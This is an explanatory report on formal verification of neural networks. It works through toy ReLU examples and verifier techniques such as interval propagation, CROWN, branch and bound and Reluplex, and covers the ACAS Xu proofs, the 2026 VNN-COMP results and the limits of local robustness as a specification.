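# Formal verification of machine-learning systems as evidence for regulators, and bounds on noise in high-dimensional data

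## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated set. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the practice to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. He proved a small lemma for each instruction and then combined the lemmas, as proofs about programs still do. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how aircraft manufacturers now use such proofs on flight software under DO-178C, a certification standard that accepts them.

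Neural networks are hard to verify this way because the tasks they perform often lack a precise definition. Turing could compare the routine with the mathematical definition of a factorial, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore try to prove that a network does or does not do some particular thing, rather than that it is fully correct. Regulators have a reason to care whether this works because, as Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box*, the EU's AI Act requires developers to show that high-risk systems are robust but sets neither a measurable threshold nor a method for checking one.

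### A trained network is a fixed function

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image into a score for each possible label. It does so in layers, with the output of each layer feeding the next. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds a constant, and passes every result through a simple activation function. The most common in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

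Bollig gives an example of a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and three ReLU units, which compute relu(x₁ − x₂), relu(x₂) and relu(−x₂). The output is the sum of the first two minus the third. Since relu(x₂) − relu(−x₂) is x₂, the output equals max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. This calculation is a proof about a neural network, and it holds for every pair of real numbers.

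Bollig then sets beside it a network N of the same shape with different weights:

- h₁ = relu(0.33x₁ + 0.20x₂)
- h₂ = relu(−0.10x₁ + 1.13x₂)
- h₃ = relu(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)
- N = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), N returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, each close to the larger input. At (−5, −5), all three units output zero and N returns 0.07, although the maximum is −5. Someone who saw only the first three results would wrongly guess that N also computes the maximum, at least approximately.

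Networks in practical use resemble the second example, because their weights come from data. An engineer collects inputs with their correct labels and chooses a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. Gradient descent starts from random weights, finds the direction in which a small change lowers the average loss, takes a step in that direction and repeats. Nobody writes a rule for the task. Khlaaf and Ryan write in *Verification of the learned model* that the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so an analyst cannot infer its behaviour from its source code as one would with ordinary software.

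### The verification problem

After training, a neural network's weights are fixed, so the network is a mathematical function f. A specification for it consists of an input condition Φ and an output condition Ψ. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the verification problem as determining whether Ψ(f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ(x). Any input that satisfies Φ but whose output violates Ψ is a counterexample that refutes the property, so proving the property means showing that no such input exists.

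The best-known case in the literature is a network that advises an aircraft how to steer around an intruder. It scores each manoeuvre, and the system takes the one with the lowest score. One of its specifications, which Albarghouthi reproduces, has the input condition that the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while the aircraft is fast. The output condition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. Meeting this specification does not guarantee that the system will choose to do nothing, since another manoeuvre could have a lower score.

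Bollig's second network can serve as a complete worked example. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are non-negative readings from two smoke sensors, and that an alarm sounds whenever N is at least 5. The designer wants no missed alarms, so N must be at least 5 whenever either reading is at least 5. Because the readings are non-negative, h₁ is never cut off at zero. The other two units divide the inputs into three regions, and N is given by a linear formula in each.

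| Region | Output N |
|---|---|
| x₂ at least as large as x₁ | −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07 |
| x₁ larger, h₂ positive | 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07 |
| x₁ larger, h₂ zero | 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 |

In all three regions N is at least 0.9924 times the larger reading, plus 0.07. If either reading is 5 or more, N is therefore at least 5.03, so the alarm never misses a high reading. The designer might also want no false alarms, meaning that N stays below 5 whenever both readings do. This second property is false, because the readings (4.9, 0) give N = 5.35.

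The regions of a three-unit network fit in a small table, but a network with thousands of units has too many for that and needs a verifier, a program that takes a trained network and a specification and tries to prove or refute that the network meets it. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property. Urban and Miné require soundness of all formal methods but accept that a tool may have to give up completeness, because no automatic tool can decide correctness for every program. ReLU networks are easier in principle. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any property of them that linear arithmetic can express, though the running time may be impractically long.

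Incomplete verifiers use approximations to run faster, so they fail to prove some properties that are true. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, therefore allows for a third outcome, "unknown", besides "holds" and "does not hold". "Unknown" also covers cases where the verifier runs out of time. An "unknown" result is not evidence for or against the network.

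### Distance and local robustness

Most research on verifying networks concerns the property that small changes to an input should not change the answer. Writing this property down takes little knowledge of the task, but defining "small" requires a way to measure the distance between inputs. The L2 distance between two lists of numbers is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L-infinity distance is the largest single difference. The points (1, 2) and (4, 6) differ by 3 in one coordinate and 4 in the other, so their L2 distance is 5 and their L-infinity distance is 4.

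A perturbation set is the set of changed versions of an input that a claim about the network covers, often all inputs within a distance ε of the original. A network is locally robust at an input c if it gives the same answer for every input in the perturbation set of c as it gives for c. For the distance-ε set, this means class(f(x)) = class(f(c)) for every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε.

Whether local robustness holds can depend on which distance is used. For example, at the readings (4.5, 0.5), the smoke alarm's N is 4.54 and no alarm sounds. Let ε be 0.3. Under L-infinity, each reading may move by up to 0.3 independently of the other. The perturbation set then includes (4.8, 0.2), where N is 5.06 and the alarm goes off, so local robustness fails. Under L2, that point is 0.42 away, outside the set, and N stays below 4.9 everywhere inside the set, so local robustness holds.

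The gap is wider with images. Albarghouthi considers a handwritten 7 in which one pixel has changed from black (0) to white (1). The altered image is at distance 1 from the original under both measures. But the L-infinity set of radius 1 also contains the all-black and all-white images, neither of which is a 7, while in the L2 set of the same radius only a few pixels can change much.

Local robustness also doesn't guarantee correct labels, since a network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly robust. Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that robustness around individual points can support a safety argument at all, because nobody can list in advance the inputs a vehicle will meet.

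### A test score, a statistical bound and a proof

The smoke alarm also shows how a proof differs from the evidence developers usually offer. If the two readings are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 10, the alarm errs on about 0.49% of pairs of readings, and every error is a false alarm.

A tester who draws 100 pairs at random has a 61% chance of finding no errors and reporting a score of 100%. That score is accurate for those 100 pairs, but it does not show how high the error rate might still be or where the errors are.

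A statistical bound supplies the first of these. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. For 100 clean trials the limit is 2.95%, well above the true rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public test set, the limit is 0.57%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean trials. These bounds don't require access to the network's weights, which is a large part of why Levy and Perl prefer statistical certificates to proofs for commercial systems.

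The bound depends on two assumptions, and both often fail. The trials must be independent, but prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1 cut the effective number of trials by a factor of 1.9, according to a standard correction that Kaur cites. The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two distributions, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. For example, if the second smoke sensor breaks and reads 0 from then on, false alarms occur whenever the first reading falls between 4.57 and 5, which is 4.3% of the time. That exceeds the 2.95% limit that the tester had correctly derived.

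The proof that the alarm never misses still holds when the sensor is broken, because it already covered readings of the form (x₁, 0). It doesn't assume anything about which readings are common. But it required knowing the network's weights, and it doesn't show how often false alarms occur or what happens if a faulty sensor reports a negative number.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, compared testing and proof on steering networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units, driving in a simulator. At each of many positions along a road, they rendered one clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and mixed the two using a blending weight from 0 (clear) to 1 (full strength). The perturbation set covered the whole range of blending weights. A verifier bounded how far the disturbance could push the steering on average along the route, relative to a tolerance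 derived from the lane width.

On one road, a network trained only on clear images showed a steering bias of 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun, so it would have passed a check at full strength alone in both conditions. At intermediate settings, the bias reached 1.01 and 1.87 times the tolerance, and in the simulator the car left its lane on every lap under both conditions. But the laps ran at full strength, so the bias at intermediate settings cannot have directly caused those failures, and Ghalan and colleagues call their evidence for failures between the test cases preliminary. Another network, trained on all the conditions, drove safely in fog and at night but failed verification, because the perturbation set let the strength of the disturbance change from one position to the next, which never happens in the simulator.

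### What a proof is about

Every proof of this kind holds only for one object, one specification and one set of assumptions. If the developer retrains the network, the weights change and the proof no longer applies. Some of the assumptions are easy to overlook. Urban and Miné warn that a tool may be sound only for exact real numbers, while computers round. The proof about the smoke alarm also used exact arithmetic, but its margin of 0.03 makes rounding harmless there. The verifier may also contain errors. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) addresses that risk with a proof about a component of one verifier, VeRAPAk.

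A proof about a machine-learning system can concern any of four things, which are easy to confuse. The first is the training code, the program that reads the data and sets the weights. Khlaaf and Ryan ran an industrial code checker over the source code of YOLO, a system that recognises objects in images, and found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero in the training routines. These flaws are worth fixing, but a clean result would not have shown that YOLO recognises a pedestrian. The second is the trained network, the function that the finished weights define. The proofs described so far are about this function.

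A deployed program's behavior depends on its rounding, its compiler and the code that prepares its inputs. In avionics, according to Urban and Miné, a check of the source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compilation is certified too. Machine learning has similar gaps. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, a paper on the standard language for verification queries, that researchers have had to merge several network files into one before verifying them, so the file they verify differs from the files that run.

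The fourth and last object is the system in its surroundings, with its sensors, its motors and the people nearby. A proof about this object needs a mathematical description of how the surroundings behave, and Albarghouthi observes that the proof must usually cover arbitrarily many steps in time. The smoke alarm shows how much the second and fourth objects can differ. If both sensors fail during a fire and read zero, the network outputs 0.07, as its specification permits, and no alarm sounds.

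## How do verifiers prove a property, and how large a network can they handle?

A three-row table was enough to describe what the smoke-alarm network does because its three ReLU units allowed only a few combinations of active and inactive units. For any input, a ReLU unit is either active, passing its value through unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. A network with n units can therefore have up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear formula for the output. For 300 units, that number has 91 digits. Verifiers avoid listing the combinations by calculating limits on the output that hold for all of them at once, and they examine separate cases only where those limits are too loose to prove the property.

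A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show the main methods:

- h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = relu(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the property to prove is that y always exceeds 0.15. The property is true because the smallest value y takes is 0.2, but not every method can prove it.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation calculates a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.9. It is never negative, so h₁ has the same limits. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The lower limit on y is then 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the upper limit is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

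These limits are correct but loose, because y ranges only from 0.2 to 0.6. The unit h₁ equals 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.2, and h₂ reaches 0.5 only when x₁ is 0.6, so no input produces both values. Intervals don't track how the two units are related, and in a deep network the resulting looseness builds up from layer to layer. However, the method takes only roughly twice the work of running the network once.

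Urban and Miné place intervals within abstract interpretation, a general theory of approximating what programs do. Such an analysis covers every real behaviour of a program and some impossible ones. Any property that holds for this larger set also holds for the program, so the method is sound, but it can raise false alarms. The limit of −0.2 is an example, since no input brings y near it.

### Linear relaxation

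A verifier can keep the connection between units by bounding each one with a formula in the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. The first unit is active over the whole input set, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. The second is undecided: its incoming value z = x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.5, on both sides of zero. Over that range the graph of relu(z) is bent, but it never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, which is (5/6)(z + 0.1). Since h₂ enters y with a minus sign, an upper limit on h₂ gives a lower limit on y:

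y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (5/6)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = (1/6)x₁ + (11/6)x₂ − 1/12

A linear formula takes its smallest value at a corner of the input set. Here that corner is x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, where the formula equals about 0.133. This is much better than −0.2 but still below 0.15.

CROWN bounds the output of a network of any depth by working backward. It writes the output as a linear formula in the last layer of units, then replaces each undecided unit with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain in the formula.

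Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 can serve as the line below a ReLU. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the verifier α,β-CROWN, which uses gradient ascent to find slopes that give tight limits. In the small network, a slope of a gives an upper limit on y of 0.9 − 0.3a. A slope of 0 does no better than intervals, while a slope of 1 gives 0.6, the true maximum. Every slope in the permitted range gives a valid limit, so a poor choice can prevent the verifier from finding a proof but cannot produce a false one.

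### Branch and bound

The remaining gap comes entirely from the undecided unit, and the verifier can close it by checking the unit's two states separately. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the unit is active, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, and y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the unit is inactive, h₂ is zero, and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.3. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y is never below 0.2 and the property holds.

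The limit of 0.3 does not use the condition x₁ ≤ x₂ that defines its case. β-CROWN, part of α,β-CROWN, uses such conditions. Because x₁ − x₂ is at most zero in this case, adding any positive multiple of it to the formula for y cannot raise the result, so the new formula is still a valid lower limit. Adding it once turns x₁ + x₂ into 2x₁, which is at least 0.4, the exact minimum for this case.

On a larger network, the verifier repeats these steps. It calculates a limit for each open case, closes the cases in which the limit proves the property, and splits another undecided unit in the rest. Once a case has no undecided units, its output is a single linear formula, and the verifier either proves the property for that case or finds a real counterexample. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks. But k undecided units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, so the method depends on closing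 most of them early. Fast tools process many cases at once on graphics processors.

The verifier can also prove the property without any linear relaxation by splitting the inputs. If it cuts the range of x₁ into nine equal pieces, plain intervals give a lower limit of about 0.156 on each piece, which is enough for the proof. This method suits networks with few inputs. Small colour images in a common test set have 3,072 input values, so halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLU units on larger networks.

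### Searching for a counterexample

A verifier can also assume that the property fails and search for an input that violates it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) does this with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex cannot handle a ReLU directly, so Reluplex gives each unit two variables, its value before and after the ReLU, and at first does not require them to satisfy the ReLU rule. It looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints, then repairs the pairs that break the ReLU rule one by one. It splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only after it has had to repair that unit's pair five times.

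As it runs, Reluplex tightens the limits on its variables, which is enough to prove the property for the small network without a split. A counterexample would need y ≤ 0.15. Since h₁ is at least 0.3 and h₂ = h₁ − y, h₂ would have to be at least 0.15. Because h₂ would be positive, its unit would be active and y would equal 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. This contradicts y ≤ 0.15, so there is no counterexample. In experiments on real networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

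They also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three quickly but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear property is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast algorithm for deciding whether one exists would also give fast algorithms for a very large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

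Checking that a counterexample exists is easy given a list of the units active at it, because what remains is a linear problem, which computers solve quickly.

The other half of the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT, the task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause has a form such as "a or b or not c". With true written as 1 and false as 0, a ReLU unit can compute relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 0 if this clause holds and 1 if it fails. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, the second output adds up relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier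 that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

This result concerns the worst case, and individual problems can be much easier. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a benchmark for the VNN-COMP competition by encoding 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks. The puzzles have up to 100 variables, and so up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Four verifiers in the 2026 competition answered all 100 correctly within the time limit.

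### The collision-avoidance proofs

The specification about a slow, distant intruder comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to an early prototype of this system. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the intruder's distance and speed, and 300 ReLU units in six layers. It scores five advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out an error between the tested points.

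| Property | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, distant intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | all proved | 11 hours |
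| Consistent advice in a particular region (six properties) | 1 for each | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 timeout | 5 to 50 hours for each answer |

Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 refutations and ran out of time on five queries. The 35 refutations in the second row reflected acceptable behaviour that the property had ruled out. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory, so they may keep recommending a turn when the intruder is already far away. Katz and colleagues also note that Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers and so does not strictly guarantee soundness.

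These networks are still a standard test, and verifiers now handle them much faster. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered all of them, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 queries in the results, all of which ended in proofs. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since the leading tools now run on graphics processors.

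### The 2026 competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers since 2020. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of queries, and each query consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026 the main track had 13 verifiers and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 queries in total.

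A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for each incorrect result. Guessing therefore raises a tool's point total only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points receives a score of 100, and the others receive scores in proportion to their points. A tool's overall score is the sum of its benchmark scores, at most 2,400.

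| Tool | Score | Queries answered correctly | Incorrect results | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | new |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | 2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 4 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | new |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 | new |
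| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | new |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 | new |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 | 7 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | new |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of the queries. It had also won the previous year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that only seven tools completed that year's evaluation and that the main track had 16 benchmarks. The points for correct and incorrect results did not change between the two years, but the overall scores are not comparable because the benchmarks changed and each score depends on the best tool in the field. α,β-CROWN combined linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors in both years.

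The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the techniques described above with its own branch-and-bound solver. It finished within 3% of the winner and far ahead of nnenum, an older tool from the same university. The organisers recorded no incorrect results from vibecheck.

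### What counts as an incorrect result

For a regulator, the column of incorrect results matters more than the ranking, since a false proof is worse than no proof. But the column also includes violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype by a single developer, has 955 incorrect results, 661 of them on the safeNLP benchmark. Its developer traced many of the failures to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples, so much of this total may not be false proofs. NeuralSAT has 94 incorrect results, 86 of them on safeNLP. Its total there was −3,270 points, but the scoring counts a negative total as zero, so errors beyond that point did not lower its score further, and it still finished fourth.

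The column can also undercount false proofs. The correct answer to most queries is unknown, so when tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues accept the answer of the tool that reports a violation if its counterexample is valid. Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds the violation. A low count can therefore be weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if none of the outputs it finds comes near a violation. Its developer acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound, yet the competition recorded only two incorrect results for it.

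ACT's result on a benchmark of small image-recognition networks raises a similar difficulty. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool more than 111. ACT may have a better method for these networks. But the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the queries with counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

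Two benchmarks address this problem. Manino's logic puzzles have answers known in advance, and all 14 of SuperSimple's incorrect results were on these puzzles. SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary search methods tend to miss, and the winner's one incorrect result was on this benchmark. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to back each proof with a certificate that a separate program can check.

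### Why the number of parameters misleads

Bollig calls scalability an essential criterion for verification methods because networks can have millions of parameters. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, recognises objects in photographs and has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark. Some of those properties allow changes to all 150,528 input values at once, but others allow changes to only a single pixel, so proofs of them cover a tiny set of inputs however large the network is.

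The networks on which ACT reported 200 proofs are vision transformers, which process images with the same kind of architecture as language models. They have at most 76,000 parameters, about 1,800 times fewer than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of the queries. In these queries, every input value could change by up to 1/255 of its range. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had already cut the transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible. These transformers label about 60% of images correctly on a ten-category test, far too few for a developer to deploy them. The two success rates do not fairly measure relative difficulty, because the team also removed the transformer queries that a simple method could prove. Even so, the comparison shows that parameter count alone does not predict whether a verifier will succeed.

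A better guide is the number of units the input set leaves undecided. In the small network above, if the lower limit of x₁ were 0.3 instead of 0.2, x₁ − x₂ could never be negative. Both units would be active throughout, and linear relaxation would give the exact minimum of 0.2 without a split. When the bounds decide every unit in a network of any size, the network is a single linear formula over that input set, and one backward pass settles the property. Widening the input set generally adds undecided units, and each one can double the number of cases.

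Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University used a tool called ReluSplitter to rewrite networks into larger ones that compute the same function but have more undecided units. The rewriting makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it is true. The two leading tools answered all 120 queries in the resulting benchmark, while SuperSimple, which never splits cases, answered 52.

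The number of inputs matters as well. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools answered every query, including SobolBox, which relies on sampling. The type of unit can matter even more. On three traffic-sign networks with fewer than 2 million parameters, whose units output only +1 or −1, no tool proved any property. The winner refuted 36 of the 45 properties and left the rest open.

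Training also affects how hard a network is to verify, sometimes enough to outweigh the effect of a larger input set. Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, with 10,000 queries for each network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. For networks trained for changes of up to 2/255, widening the network raised the share of queries that timed out from 6.6% to 14.3%. For networks trained for changes of up to 8/255, the share was 1.3% at both widths, even though the input sets were larger. But these networks labelled about 57% of the test images correctly, compared with roughly 84% for those trained for the smaller changes.

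None of the benchmarks comes close to the size of a large language model. The safeNLP queries concern text, including questions about whether a user is talking to a machine, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers. The verifier checks only a classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units.

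## Can we write down what a learned function must not do?

Somebody had to write a specification for every query in the 2026 competition, but a common argument is that nobody can write one for the tasks that matter most. Such a specification would be the rule that engineers could not write in the first place, which is Bollig's point about pictures of cats. By this reasoning, "the car never misreads a stop sign" cannot be stated formally in terms of pixels, so a verifier has no property to prove.

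*CAMUS* (2019), which proposes building specifications with simulators, argues from the example of pedestrian detection that perception requirements are hard to write down. Every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. The requirement that a car detect every pedestrian also depends on where the pedestrians are, and a formula that could find them in the pixels without error would already do the network's job. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems that contain AI, calls formal specification of such perception tasks "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

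The competition's traffic-sign benchmark instead covers small changes to particular images. For each of its three networks, Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara picked three test images at random and wrote five properties per image, each allowing larger pixel changes than the one before. Proofs of all 45 properties would cover only slightly altered versions of at most nine photographs, not the new signs a car would meet on the road.

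### Which parts of the argument hold

People also use networks for tasks whose rule they already know. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, replaced a table that already held the advice. Another competition benchmark, NN4Sys, includes learned indexes, which are networks that predict where a database stores a record. The database holds the exact answer, so the specification can give, for each range of inputs, the range in which the prediction must fall. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) gives the further example of networks that learn to sort lists, a task for which programmers have long had complete specifications.

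A specification only has to separate allowed outputs from forbidden ones, and it may allow many wrong ones, so writing it can take far less knowledge than defining the right answer. For example, finding the cheapest way to run a power grid is a hard optimisation problem, but checking that the power entering each junction equals the power leaving it takes only addition. Bollig similarly replies that anyone can require that an image keep its label after a small change, or that a lending model ignore certain features of the applicant.

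The argument does hold for perception. "Never misread a stop sign" has a simple output condition, since the label must be "stop". The input condition is hard to write because it has to pick out the images that show a stop sign. Forbidding outputs doesn't help, because whether "yield" is forbidden depends on what the image shows.

### Properties that engineers have written

The properties in use avoid this difficulty because either the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as speed or temperature, or the property compares the network's outputs with one another. Ladner and colleagues describe examples of both.

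**If-then rules.** Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. Some of its specifications require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. A network could meet such a rule by always returning the middle of the expected range, however worn the component was. The rule also depends on the engineers choosing the right range.

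A function f is **monotone** if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′, so that raising an input never lowers the output. In an example from Seshia and colleagues, a lender that approves a loan applicant should also approve one who differs only in having a higher income. NN4Sys requires monotonicity of networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return, although a monotone estimator could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand every time.

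The smoke alarm from the first section is not monotone. At the readings (4.9, 0), N is 5.35 and the alarm sounds. If the second reading rises to 0.4, N falls to 4.97 and the alarm stops, although there is more smoke. Neither output breaks the designer's rule against missed alarms, since all the readings are below 5. The fault appears only when someone compares the two outputs. For this reason, Seshia and colleagues classify monotonicity as a hyperproperty, a property that no single run of the program can violate.

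**Physical constraints.** Haoruo Zhao of the Georgia Institute of Technology and colleagues contributed networks that predict how to run a power grid for a given demand. Their specifications limit how far a prediction may violate the constraints on power balance at each junction, line capacity, generator output, and voltage. A prediction can satisfy all of these and still make the grid needlessly expensive to run. The specifications also allow changes in demand that don't exactly follow physical laws, so a violation that a verifier finds might never arise in a real grid.

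**Local robustness** is the only one of the four properties that applies readily to images, because it compares the network's answer on an image with its answers on slightly altered versions of it. *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) noted that verification was then mainly limited to such properties. Verification has since widened to other properties, but at least eight of the 24 main benchmarks in 2026 still concern only small changes to the pixels of chosen images.

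### Why local robustness is only a stand-in

A regulator would like to know that a network will correctly classify every image it receives. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that in most cases this set of images has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is to require that the label stay constant within a small region around each training image. This requirement does not cover images outside those regions.

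The substitute also assumes that the right answer is constant in each region, which is false if the regions are too large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within L-infinity distance 0.5 of every other image. With ε at 0.5, robustness around a handwritten 3 requires the network to label the grey image as a 3, and robustness around a handwritten 5 requires it to label the same image as a 5, so no network can meet both requirements. With a smaller ε, a network may be able to meet the specification, but the specification can still require the wrong label for some images.

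Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They took a network proven, for at least 87% of the test images, to give the correct label to every image within L-infinity distance 0.4. They then looked for changes within that distance that turn one digit into another. A program searched the data for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to resemble it. People who looked at 100 of these altered images saw a new digit in 37. The network kept the original label for 96 and agreed with the people on only 63.

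One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand within the same limit. People saw a new digit in 88% of these, and the network's labels matched theirs on 12%. The proof of robustness was mathematically correct, but the property it proved required the network to give the wrong answer on many of these images.

More robust networks did worse. In a separate test that allowed changes of up to 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues kept only the altered images in which people saw a new digit. An ordinary network agreed with the people on 33% of these images, while a network trained to resist such changes agreed on none. A network that labels the original correctly and is fully robust up to 0.3 must mislabel every such image, because it has to give the altered image the same label as the original.

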